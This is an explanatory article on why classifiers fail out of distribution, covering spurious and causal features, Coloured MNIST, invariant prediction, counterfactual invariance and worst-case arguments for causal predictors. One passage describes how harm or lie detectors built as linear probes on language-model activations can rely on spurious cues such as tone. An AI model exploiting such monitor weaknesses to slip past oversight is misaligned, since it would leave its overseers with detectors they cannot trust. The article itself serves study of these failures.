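# Spurious and causal features in the out-of-distribution failures of classifiers

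## Features, distribution shift and adversarial examples

A classifier is a program that gives each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "cow" or "camel" for a photograph, or "harmful" or "harmless" for a request to a chatbot. Most classifiers of interest today are neural networks, which learn how to assign labels from labelled examples. They often work very well on new examples from the same source as the training examples, but much worse on examples from another source. A person who can alter the input can also often make them fail with a change too small to see. A common explanation for both weaknesses is that classifiers rely on spurious features, which are properties of the input that correlate with the label without being its cause or its effect, where causal features would have kept working. How much of the failure does this explain?

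The usual illustration is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). Someone trains a network to tell cows from camels, using photographs that mostly show cows on green pasture and camels in deserts. The network reduces its training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige landscapes "camel", so it fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach. The story has some basis in fact, since *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) included photographs of cows by the sea that a commercial image tagger had missed or labelled poorly. The camels and the two-colour rule are hypothetical. The thought experiment therefore illustrates the spurious-feature explanation but is not evidence that it holds for any particular classifier.

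### Features and standard training

A feature is a function of the input that a classifier can use to predict the label. For a photograph, the input is a list of pixel values. The share of green pixels is a function of that list, and so is the degree to which the picture contains a hump, although the second is far harder to compute. A neural network learns its features during training, in the layers of arithmetic between the pixels and the output, rather than having them picked by hand.

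Standard training, which textbooks call empirical risk minimisation, works as follows. The developer has n labelled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) and a network f with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. A loss function ℓ gives a large value when the output f(x) is far from the correct label y and a small one when it is close. Training looks for the weights that minimise the average loss:

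(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

A classifier is usually trained by gradient descent, which computes how the average loss would respond to a small change in each weight, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) describes the simplest practice when the examples come from several sources, which is to pool them all and ignore which source each one came from.

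The training objective has no term for what makes an animal a cow, so a rule about green pixels and a rule about humps score equally well if they lower the average loss by the same amount.

### What held-out accuracy leaves open

To test a classifier, developers set aside a random part of the data before training and afterwards count how many of these held-out examples it labels correctly. Because the split is random, both parts follow the same distribution, so combinations of cows, camels, grass, sand and bad lighting are about equally common in each. A high held-out score therefore shows that the network has not merely memorised its training pictures, but it does not show which feature the network used.

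If every cow in a held-out set of 1,000 photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a rule that uses only the ground classifies all 1,000 correctly, and so does a rule that uses only the animal's shape. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) built a toy dataset with three such rules. Its pictures show stars, always in the top right or bottom left corner, and moons, always in one of the other two. One can sort them by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules work on held-out pictures, so separating them requires pictures that differ systematically from the training data. For instance, if the sizes are randomised, the counting rule fails but the other two still work.

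*Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) objects to the usual story of a classifier that learns to recognise cows by the grass around them. If grass appears in only 80% of the cow pictures, the paper argues, the data already contain enough information to show that grass is not "cow", because the cow itself is in all of them. Suppose a training set has 450 cows on grass, 50 cows on sand, 450 camels on sand and 50 camels on grass. A rule based on the ground scores 90% and a perfect rule based on shape scores 100%, so the data do favour shape. But shape rules are seldom perfect, and one that goes wrong on the 100 blurriest pictures also scores 90%. If all the cows then stand in deserts and all the camels in meadows at test time, as Nagarajan and colleagues imagine, the ground rule drops to zero while the shape rule stays at 90%, provided the new pictures are no blurrier than the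 old.

A developer who suspected the background could have found this out earlier by scoring the 100 pictures with the unusual ground separately, since a rule based on the ground gets all of them wrong. This check requires a reason to suspect the background, a record of each picture's background, and enough unusual pictures for a meaningful score, none of which the overall score provides.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe the problem in general terms in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different classifiers with about the same held-out performance. If the procedure selects only for that performance, which one it returns is arbitrary, and it may not return a classifier that relies on the right features even if one exists in the set. *Predicting is not Understanding*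 (2022) treats underspecification as a consequence of how the training objective is defined. The objective measures loss on one source of data, so it leaves performance on any other source undetermined.

### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of a classifier's training data and that of the data people use it on. Data from the second distribution are called out-of-distribution, or OOD. An environment is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, one year or one country. In Arjovsky and colleagues' version of the cow story, 80% of the cows in one environment stand on green pasture and 90% in another, because the second set of pictures comes from a different country. In a dataset that Beery and colleagues assembled, the environments are physical places. The pictures come from motion-triggered wildlife cameras, each fixed to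 one spot, so a new camera shows the same species against a new background. *WildIng* (2026) pairs these pictures with photographs from the African savanna to test recognition across regions.

The random split hides shifts of this sort. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a widely used dataset of handwritten digits. The digits came from different writers under different conditions, and MNIST's creators shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. Shuffling also discarded the information about what stays the same across writers.

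Definitions of out-of-distribution (OOD) data vary somewhat. The glossary of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it as data collected at a different time from the training data, and possibly under different conditions or in a different environment. Time alone is a weak criterion, because photographs of the same herd in the same field a week later may have practically the same distribution. The type of shift also matters. A test set with more camels, one with darker pictures and one with reversed backgrounds are all OOD, but only the last makes a rule based on the ground fail where it used to succeed.

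### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that the classifier gets it wrong. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, describe a picture x of a panda, which a network labels correctly, and a second picture that looks identical to a human eye and gets a different, wrong label. In symbols, the attacker wants a change δ such that

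‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ y,

where ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, ε is a small limit on it, and y is the correct label. The limit is there to ensure that the panda is still a panda. NIST's glossary leaves it out and covers any modified input that makes a model misbehave, which would include a road sign under a coat of paint.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported adversarial examples in deep image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for changes to an image that maximise the network's prediction error. Whereas training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed images, this search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it.

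*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) treats an adversarial example as a very small distribution shift, a tiny but targeted violation of the assumption that training and test data share a distribution. The targeting matters because a beach is sandy whichever classifier is used, while an attacker searches an enormous number of possible changes for one that makes a particular classifier fail on a particular picture. The two kinds of failure may have the same origin, but the definitions don't guarantee it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) took adversarial examples to suggest that classifiers with excellent test scores have not learned the concepts that really determine the label. People give a similar explanation when a classifier fails to recognize a cow on a beach. This explanation leaves open whether the attacker's change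 acts on features that predict the label in natural data or on something else.

### Causal graphs and interventions

Describing a feature as causal or non-causal requires a way to represent causes, such as a causal graph, which has a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), an arrow from one variable to another means, roughly, that the value of the first makes a difference to the value of the second by a route that does not pass through any other variable in the graph.

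To intervene on a variable is to set its value from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it and leaving the rest of the system alone. In the encyclopedia's example of a gas grill, the knob controls the gas, the gas and the igniter control the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. Pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it with a match sets the flame from outside. This affects the meat, which is downstream of the flame, but does not turn the knob. On the graph, the intervention deletes the arrows that point into the flame and keeps the others.

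Schölkopf and colleagues use an old example to show why this goes beyond correlation. In Europe the number of storks is a reasonable predictor of the human birth rate. Let the stork count be the feature and the birth rate the label. Three small graphs would each account for the correlation, and they differ in how the variables respond to interventions:

| Graph | Someone changes the number of storks | Someone changes the birth rate |
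|---|---|---|
| Feature → label: storks bring babies | Births change | Storks stay as they were |
| Feature ← label: babies attract storks | Births stay as they were | Storks change |
| Feature ← common cause → label: economic development affects both | Births stay as they were | Storks stay as they were |

Without further assumptions, no amount of passively collected data on storks and births can distinguish between the three graphs. A predictor based on storks can have the same held-out accuracy under each of them. The graphs imply different outcomes only when something interferes with the system, deliberately or not. Schölkopf and colleagues count as interference changes in people's tastes over time, or a mismatch between carefully controlled training data and the data a model receives in use.

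In image classification, the causal arrow often runs from the label to the image. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a handwritten 7, where the writer's intention to write a 7 moves the hand that produces the image. Similarly, the cow in front of the camera causes the cow-shaped patch of pixels. The grass fits the third graph better, because the photographer's location determines both which animal is likely to be there and what the ground looks like. Moving the cow to a beach would change the background without changing the label.

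### Detectors, linear probes and AUROC

A detector is a classifier for a property somebody wants to monitor, such as harm in a request to a language model (a neural network that produces text) or a lie in its answer. Detectors can have the cow problem too. If the harmful requests in the training data all come from internet forums and the harmless ones from school exercises, a detector could separate them by tone and score as well on held-out data as one that responds to the harm.

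Many detectors are linear probes. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe computes a score w·h + b from such a list h by multiplying each activation by a weight, summing the results and adding a constant. Training adjusts only w and b, not the language model, so it takes little compute. The probe can use anything that the activations express linearly, whether or not the developer intended it to.

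The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is a common measure of how well a detector ranks cases. The curve plots the share of positives that the detector catches against the share of negatives that it wrongly flags as the alarm threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. If two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.6, and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the harmful request scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means that the ranking is reversed. For example, a classifier that identifies cows by the grass under them would score below 0.5 if the cows were in the desert and the other animals were on grass.

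### Three questions

Discussions of spurious features tend to conflate three questions: which features a classifier uses, whether those features are causally related to the label, and whether their use explains a given failure.

Testers can investigate which features a classifier uses by editing its inputs. D'Amour and colleagues describe contrastive evaluations, in which the tester modifies one input in a specific way and checks whether the output changes when it should not. For example, the tester might put sand behind a cow that was pictured on grass. If the label changes, the classifier was using the background or reacting to clumsy editing, which is a standing concern with such tests. Because the question is about the program, the tester doesn't need to know why cows live on grass.

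Inspecting a network cannot settle whether its features are causally related to the label, because that depends on the world. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when it is not expected to hold in the future as it held in the past. This definition directly concerns stability rather than causation, and a feature can be causally related to the label even if its correlation with the label is unstable. D'Amour and colleagues discuss photographs of skin lesions in which doctors had drawn ink marks around the lesions they judged cancerous. If the doctors judged reasonably well, the ink is an indirect effect of the disease, so the correlation is not spurious in the strict sense of lacking a causal basis. But the ink will be missing when the classifier is used to help a doctor who has not yet judged the lesion.

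Even a classifier that is known to use grass to identify cows may fail on a beach for some other reason. The picture may be dark or blurred, or the cow may be far away or half hidden by a rock. Beery and colleagues list all of these among the difficulties of wildlife photographs. Blaming the background for a particular error means claiming that the classifier would have been right about the same cow on grass. A classifier can also rely on grass for years and never fail, if it is only given pictures of pastures.

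D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure caused by spurious features. In a structural failure, a classifier needs the feature to get the best possible score on the training distribution. Ink marks, for example, can reflect a doctor's knowledge that isn't otherwise visible in the photograph. In an underspecified failure, a classifier without the feature would have scored just as well, but training produced one that uses it. Networks trained in the same way should share a structural defect, whereas a defect caused by underspecification can vary between training runs, even if they differ only in their random seed.

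## How causal, spurious and anticorrelated features are told apart

In the strict, statistical sense, a correlation is spurious if it arises by coincidence or from a common cause. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) traces how machine-learning researchers have departed from this meaning. They often call a correlation spurious for its practical effects, for instance because it hurts a model's performance or conflicts with an aim such as fairness. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) begins with the statistical meaning, but its formal definition requires a spurious attribute to be "non-predictive" of the label. Taken literally, this excludes the grass behind the cows, which predicts the label very well in the training data.

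Much of the confusion comes from conflating a feature's causal relation to the label with how its correlation with the label changes across environments. Either can vary while the other stays fixed.

### Causal relation and stability

A feature can correlate with a label for five reasons. The feature may cause the label, as smoking causes lung cancer, or the label may cause the feature, as lung cancer causes weight loss. The two may also share a common cause, which is called confounding. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) suggests that people who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothes. Book reviews would then be more positive and get more "helpful" votes, even if a positive tone did nothing to make a review helpful.

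Selection creates a correlation by keeping some cases and dropping others. Veitch and colleagues imagine a dataset limited to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, the horror films in the dataset will have higher scores, even if the two genres are equally good overall. Finally, a feature can match the label by coincidence in a small dataset. Only common causes, selection and coincidence make a feature spurious in the strict sense.

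Suppose a feature and a label each take two values equally often. If they agree in 90% of cases, their correlation coefficient is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and a classifier that predicts the label by matching it to the feature is right 90% of the time. In a new environment, the correlation may stay the same, weaken (at 70% agreement, for example), vanish at 50% or reverse below 50%. At 10% agreement the coefficient is −0.8, and the feature is anticorrelated. The feature is as informative as before, but the same classifier is now wrong 90% of the time.

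Examples of the combinations follow, several of them hypothetical.

| Feature's relation to the label | Correlation stays | Weakens | Vanishes | Reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Smoking and lung cancer, at two hospitals with similar patients | Infection and death, after treatment improves | Exposure to a virus and illness, once everyone is immune | Cold weather and high electricity use, in a country that heats with electricity and then in one that mainly cools |
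| Effect | A symptom that a disease produces equally often everywhere | Weight loss and lung cancer, after screening finds cases earlier | Doctors' ink marks and skin cancer, before any doctor has looked | Colour and label in Coloured MNIST, described below |
| Common cause | A falling barometer and a storm | Pasture and cows, in a country where more cows live on sand | Pasture and cows, in a zoo where all the animals stand on concrete | Pasture and cows, where the cows are in the desert and the camels in meadows |
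| Selection | Genre and score, on sites that all require 100 reviews | Genre and score, on a site that requires 50 | Genre and score, on a site that lists every film | Genre and score, on a site that lists horror films only if they are notoriously bad |
| Coincidence | Only by luck | Only by luck | A dozen training pictures in which all the cows happen to face left | Only by luck |

Coincidental correlations vanish in enough new data because nothing sustains them. Every other row of the table has entries in all four columns, so knowing the causal relation doesn't tell you whether the correlation is stable. For example, a barometer reading is a spurious feature for predicting storms, but its correlation with them is stable because a drop in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm in every country.

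Weight loss is an anticausal but unstable feature for predicting a lung cancer diagnosis. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that screens people aged 55 to 74 for lung cancer if they have ever smoked, and tests others only if they come to a doctor with symptoms. If screening were extended to more ages and to people who have never smoked, doctors would find some cancers earlier, in patients who have not yet lost much weight. Cancer would still cause weight loss, but weight loss would predict a diagnosis less well.

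The relationship between a feature and a label can also be stable in one direction but not the other. Suppose that at two hospitals, a symptom occurs in 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. At the first, half of the patients have the disease, so 90% of those with the symptom have it. At the second, only 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease. The symptom occurs in 90 of them and in 90 of the 900 patients without the disease, so only half of those with the symptom have the disease. The disease produces the symptom at the same rate in both hospitals, but the symptom is weaker evidence of the disease at the second. Butler and colleagues classify this as label shift, in which the outcome becomes more or less common while its manifestations stay the same.

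### Coloured MNIST

The best-known test case for spurious features is Coloured MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from handwritten digits to test their training method, invariant risk minimisation. They gave each picture a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, then flipped it with a probability of 25% to get the final label that the classifier has to predict. They coloured pictures with final label 1 red and those with final label 0 green, but swapped the colour in 10% of pictures in one training environment, 20% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

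A classifier that identifies every digit correctly and ignores colour is wrong only on images whose labels were flipped when the dataset was made, while one that predicts 1 for red and 0 for green is wrong only on images whose colour doesn't match their label.

| Environment | Accuracy from colour only | Accuracy from shape only |
|---|---|---|
| Training, 10% wrong colours | 90% | 75% |
| Training, 20% wrong colours | 80% | 75% |
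| Test, 90% wrong colours | 10% | 75% |

If the training environments are equally large, colour scores 85% on the pooled data. A classifier that uses both features cannot improve on this. Shape and colour disagree on 32.5% of the training pictures, made up of 21.25% where colour is right and 11.25% where shape is right. The best policy is therefore to follow colour whenever they disagree, which gives the same answers as using colour alone. The failure is structural because no classifier that ignores colour can match the best training score.

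The network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained in the standard way scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test environment. Its training score is above the 85% that any rule could reach on new pictures of the same kind, so it must have memorised some of the training pictures. Its test score is above the 10% that colour alone would give, so it did not rely only on colour. It would get about this score if it used shape instead of colour on one in nine of the pictures where the two indicate different labels. A network given only grey versions of the pictures scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test environment, just under the 75% ceiling for shape alone.

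The colour rule's accuracy fell from 85% to 10%. If the colours in the test environment had been random, it would have been 50%, so losing the correlation explains 35 points of the fall and reversing it explains the other 40.

Arjovsky and colleagues call the link between colour and label spurious, by which they mean unstable. The link is unstable, but it is not spurious in the causal sense, because the recipe computes the colour from the final label. The standard example of a spurious feature is therefore anticausal. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) recognise this in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* and add versions in which the link comes from selection, from confounding, or from confounding and an anticausal link together. Standard training did badly out of distribution on the confounded, anticausal and combined versions however much data it had, but on the selection version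 it did about as well as invariant risk minimisation.

Whether shape is a cause or an effect of the label depends on what the label stands for. In plain MNIST the label is the digit the writer had in mind, which caused the shape on the page. In Coloured MNIST the recipe derives the label from the digit, so shape is a cause. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue between two fictional students about this point. One recalls a lecture that treated digit recognition as anticausal. The other replies that most image labels are annotations, which people produce by looking at the pixels, so the picture causes the label. Both can be right, since they have different labels in mind. An X-ray labelled with a biopsy result fits the anticausal description better, because nobody derived the label from the image.

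### Editing the input

As with the storks, intervening on a feature shows whether it causes the label, but showing that the feature is an effect of the label requires intervening on the label. Anyone with the code for Coloured MNIST can change a label and see the colour change as a result, but few labels outside synthetic data are so easy to manipulate.

More often, researchers edit inputs to test a classifier. Veitch and colleagues give this kind of test a formal definition. Let Z be a property that should make no difference to the prediction, such as the tone of a review when the task is to identify the type of product. Let X(z) be the text that would have existed if Z had taken the value z and all else had stayed the same. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

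f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

In Coloured MNIST, if Z is the colour, the shape-only classifier meets this condition and the colour-only classifier violates it on every picture. The analyst has to decide which properties should make no difference, since the definition doesn't specify them. Veitch and colleagues accept this, and say that whether it is reasonable to use a film's genre to predict sentiment depends on the application.

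Nobody can check the condition exactly, because each real review has only one version. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive consequences that can be tested on ordinary data. If the label causes the text, as when a reviewer picks a star rating and writes to match it, the classifier's output must be independent of Z among reviews with the same label. In other cases the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review was helpful. When the label and Z also share a common cause, the output must be independent of Z across all reviews. These requirements are generally incompatible, so a developer has to know the causal direction to choose between them.

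In one experiment, Veitch and colleagues trained networks to predict from Amazon reviews whether a product carried the tag "Clothing". The product type influences the text, so this is an anticausal task. They then replaced positive adjectives in the reviews with negative ones and vice versa. Penalizing violations of the right condition during training made the networks less sensitive to this swap, while penalizing violations of the wrong condition made them more sensitive. In another experiment, positive tone went with helpfulness in only 30% of the training reviews. On test data where the figure was 80%, which reverses the correlation, a network trained without a penalty did worse than chance. Networks trained with the right penalty did better on the shifted data and somewhat worse on data like the training data.

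Satisfying the testable condition does not guarantee counterfactual invariance, since an average can stay the same while individual predictions change. A counterfactually invariant classifier may also have to ignore useful information. For example, enthusiasm may lead a reviewer to write a longer, more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. A classifier that is invariant to enthusiasm must ignore the extra detail, even if detail is helpful in every environment.

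### Comparing environments

If the data come from several environments, researchers can look for stable relations without editing the data. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses the fact that, given the values of all its direct causes, a label has the same distribution in every environment, provided that nothing interferes with the label itself or with a hidden common cause. The method tries every set of features and discards the sets whose relation to the label differs significantly between environments. It identifies as causes only the features that belong to every remaining set.

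Peters and colleagues illustrate the idea with data from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene varied more in experiments where researchers had disabled other genes than in those where they had not. Once the activity of a second gene was taken into account, the difference was no longer significant. The second gene is therefore a plausible cause of the first gene's activity, although failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than finding one.

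In both training environments of Coloured MNIST, 75% of images whose shape indicates label 1 have label 1, so shape passes. Colour fails because 90% of red images have label 1 in one environment and 80% in the other. But the full method would not identify shape as a cause, because it keeps only features that appear in every set that passes. The empty set, which means always predicting 50%, also passes because both environments have equal numbers of the two labels. The method is cautious by design and identifies no cause where the data allow several explanations.

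The test can detect a spurious feature only if the feature's relationship to the label differs between training environments. If colour had mismatched the label in 15% of examples in both training environments, it would have passed, and only the test environment would have shown that it was spurious. Peters and colleagues note that many sets of features look invariant when the environments are identical. A real cause can also fail the test when the set of features being tested omits another cause, as happens with negation words.

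The method looks for one kind of stability, in which the label's distribution given the features stays the same across environments. The symptom described earlier fails this test because 90% of patients with the symptom have the disease at one hospital and 50% do at the other. It would pass a test of whether it occurs equally often in people with the disease at both hospitals. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, argue that different causal structures require incompatible tests. The test suited to effects can discard the information that predicts the label when it is applied to causes. Their method infers the structure from the data, which requires environments that differ in several ways.

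Observing a clear difference between environments is not enough to identify its cause. Butler and colleagues describe a fictional sepsis-prediction model that works at one hospital and fails at another because the hospitals' monitors give different readings for the same patient. Reweighting the data does not fix this, and the monitors have to be calibrated instead. More generally, the relation between inputs and outcome can change because the causal mechanism changed, because a hidden common cause shifted, or because of selection, and these can look the same in the statistics.

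### Human judgement of what belongs to the object

People can tell that pasture is not part of a cow without a causal graph. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) use this ability to sort features into core ones, which are always part of the object's definition, and spurious ones, which tend to appear with the object but are not part of it, such as fingers for "band aid".

Singla and Feizi worked with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and a network trained to resist adversarial examples. The units in the last hidden layer of such a network often respond to things people can recognise. For each of 232 classes, Singla and Feizi chose the five units that contributed most to the classification. Workers hired through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw the five pictures that activated a unit most, with heatmaps over the relevant areas, and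 decided whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers judged each unit, and their majority votes identified 160 of the 1,160 features as spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extends the work to all 1,000 classes and lists 630 spurious features out of 5,000, with at least one in 357 classes.

These judgements do not show whether a classifier uses the features, so Singla and Feizi also added noise to the regions that the workers had judged. A standard network recognised drakes, or male ducks, with 95.4% accuracy, but it depended mostly on their surroundings. Noise over any of the spurious features, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise over any of the core features, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6.

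An earlier version of the paper was titled *Causal ImageNet*, but the workers judged what belongs to an object. That is a question about the meaning of a word, and the answer implies little about whether a feature stays predictive when the data change. The workers labelled all five features for "space bar" as spurious, yet a space bar rarely appears without a keyboard around it, so a classifier that looks for the other keys might seldom go wrong. Conversely, a cow's legs are part of the cow but don't help a classifier when tall grass hides them.

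Singla and Feizi also warn that the procedure may miss properties with no particular place in the picture, such as a person's gender or race. Heatmaps need to be read with caution as well. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) put a translucent watermark on 80% of dog pictures and 20% of cat pictures. Networks trained on these had an AUROC of 0.92 on similar pictures but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, so they had learned to use it. Five popular heatmap methods highlighted the watermark in these networks, but they highlighted it nearly as strongly in networks trained with uninformative watermarks or none at all. Singla and Feizi used a different kind of heatmap, which shows what activates a single unit, and their noise test directly measures the effect on the network's answers.

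### Negation words

The word "not" is a hard case for all of these methods. In natural language inference, a classifier predicts whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In MNLI, a widely used dataset for this task, second sentences that contain a negation word are much more likely to contradict the first. Researchers commonly call this correlation spurious, like the one between a famous director's name and a positive film review.

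Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that these cases differ in kind. Replacing the director's name in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" leaves the review positive. Removing "not" from "The differential will not grow" can turn a contradiction into something else, so even a perfect reader has to take it into account. To express the difference, they use two quantities from the theory of causation. For a feature xᵢ, a label y and a fixed context, and with Y(…) for the label that the example would have after an intervention, these are

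probability of necessity = P( Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) ≠ y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, Y = y )

probability of sufficiency = P( Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) = y | Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ, Y ≠ y ).

Necessity is the chance that the label would change if someone replaced the feature, and sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label. The director's name scores low on both, while negation is often necessary but seldom sufficient. Joshi and colleagues call a feature more spurious the less sufficient it is, but they concede that this may make every word spurious, since context can change any word's effect. The word "not" would not be spurious if the term meant having no causal link to the label.

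A causal feature's correlation with the label can be very unstable. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, analyses a toy model of reviews that consist of a subject, a verb phrase that may contain a negation, and an adjective, as in "the pizza wasn't disappointing". Suppose that half of the reviews on a site are positive, and that 10% of the positive and 40% of the negative ones contain a negation. A review with a negation is then negative in 80% of cases. On another site, where people like understatement, the figures are 40% and 10%, so a review with a negation is negative in only 20% of cases. The correlation has reversed, although "not" means the same on both sites and a reader who combines the negation with the adjective gets every review right. If half of the positive and half of the negative reviews contained a negation, neither the negation nor the adjective alone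 would predict the label, even though changing either would reverse it. A cause can therefore be uncorrelated with its effect. Eisenstein concludes that identifying harmful correlations in language requires knowledge of the subject matter.

The usual tests also fail for negation. A good classifier should change its answer when someone deletes "not", so a test that requires the answer to stay the same would penalise it. Comparing the two sites would lead us to reject negation on its own but accept it together with the adjective.

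Joshi and colleagues suggest instead testing whether the feature alone is enough to produce the prediction, by collecting examples that share the feature but have different labels. This test also has problems, which they show using word overlap between the two sentences. A language model trained on MNLI tended to predict that the second sentence follows from the first when overlap was high. On high-overlap pairs where it does not follow, the model scored 93.6% if the pairs came from MNLI and 56.2% if they came from HANS, a set of examples designed to expose this tendency. But HANS also contains grammatical constructions that are rare in MNLI, so reliance on overlap may not explain the whole gap.

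Removing a feature like word overlap hurts accuracy. When Joshi and colleagues erased information about word overlap from the model's internal representation, accuracy fell sharply on high-overlap pairs where the second sentence does not follow from the first. Erasing information about a pair of exclamation marks, which they had added to the data as an irrelevant feature, made little difference.

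Researchers disagree even about the causal direction. Joshi and colleagues treat the words as causes of the label, while Veitch and colleagues treat them as effects, because the people who wrote the MNLI sentences were given a label first and had to write a sentence to fit it. Those writers also tended to use negation when they needed a contradiction, which made the correlation stronger than the meaning of "not" requires. A word can therefore contribute to a label through its meaning and also correlate with it through the annotators' habit, but only the habit is likely to be absent in other datasets.

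### Confounding that never changes

The barometer is an example of the reverse case, in which a correlation is spurious in the causal sense but not in the practical one. Pushing the needle down does not bring on a storm, so the correlation between the needle and storms is spurious in the statistical sense, which is the causal one. A forecaster can still rely on it, because air pressure moves the needle in the same way everywhere. Because the correlation is stable, it is not spurious under Arjovsky and colleagues' definition.

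Comparing environments cannot show that the barometer doesn't cause storms. If the data include both the air pressure and an accurate barometer reading, the two predict storms equally well in every environment. No feature then belongs to every set of features that passes the test in Peters and colleagues' method, so the method identifies neither as a cause. If the data include only the reading, and storms are more frequent in some places than in others, the method may identify the barometer as a cause. Air pressure is then a hidden common cause of the reading and the storms, which the method's main assumptions exclude.

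Behnam and Wang mention a similar case in medicine, where some biomarkers share a genetic cause with the disease a doctor wants to diagnose. If the genetics work the same way at every hospital, the biomarker is a good basis for a diagnosis. But a drug that changed only the biomarker would not treat the disease, and would make the biomarker useless for diagnosing it. Similarly, the barometer is reliable only while nobody moves the needle by hand, and an adversary who controls a classifier's inputs has every reason to tamper with them in this way.

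## The argument that causal features generalise

The argument that causal features generalise is that changing a cause of the label also changes the label, in the way that a predictor based on the cause predicts. Someone can change a mere correlate or an effect of the label without changing the label, so a predictor based on either can fail. For example, moving a barometer's needle by hand makes it useless for predicting storms, but air pressure stays a good guide.

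### Premises and conclusion

The argument has four premises:

1. The inputs include every direct cause of the label.
2. The mechanism that produces the label from those causes is the same in every environment.
3. Environments differ only through interventions on variables other than the label.
4. Those interventions may be arbitrarily large.

The conclusion is that a predictor built on the causes has the smallest worst-case error. In symbols, it is the f that solves

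min_f max_{e ∈ 𝓔} Rₑ(f), where Rₑ(f) = 𝔼ₑ[(Y − f(X))²].

X is the features, Y is the label (a number, in this version) and f(X) is the prediction. 𝓔 is the set of environments where the predictor may be used, and e is one of them. 𝔼ₑ is the average over cases from e, so Rₑ(f) is the mean squared error in e. The maximum is the error in the environment where f does worst, and the minimum is taken over predictors to find the one for which this worst error is smallest.

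In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) assume that some set of features has the same relation to the label in every training environment and in the test environment. They prove that the best predictor using only those features has the lowest worst-case error over all distributions that preserve this relation. The direct causes of the label form such a set, as long as no intervention acts on the label itself.

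For every environment e in the set 𝓔, the set also contains an environment with the same causes and labels in which every other feature is random noise. No predictor can beat the causal one there, and the causal predictor has the same error there as in e because it ignores the other features. Any other predictor's worst-case error is therefore at least as high as the causal predictor's error in every environment in 𝓔.

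### A worked example

Let X₁ be a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. Let Y = X₁ + noise and X₂ = bY + noise, where the noise terms are independent and each has variance 1. For example, X₁ could be how much someone smokes, Y the damage to their lungs and X₂ how much they cough. The number b is how strongly Y affects X₂, and b = 1 in training.

The causal predictor is X₁ itself. It misses Y only by the noise, so its squared error is 1 whatever b is. With b = 1, X₂ also misses Y by noise of variance 1, so the best policy is to average the two clues. Standard training therefore finds (X₁ + X₂)/2, whose error is 0.5. For other values of b, substituting the equations for Y and X₂ gives an error of

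(1 − b)²/4 + (1 − b/2)² + 1/4.

If the effect reverses, so that b = −1, the predictor that uses it has an error of 3.5. If the effect vanishes, as it might in a hospital that gives everyone cough medicine, the error is 1.5. The causal predictor has an error of 1, so it does better when the shift is large or reverses the effect. It does worse under milder shifts, where b stays between about 0.38 and 2.62. If the effect halves in strength, for example, the predictor that uses it has an error of 0.875.

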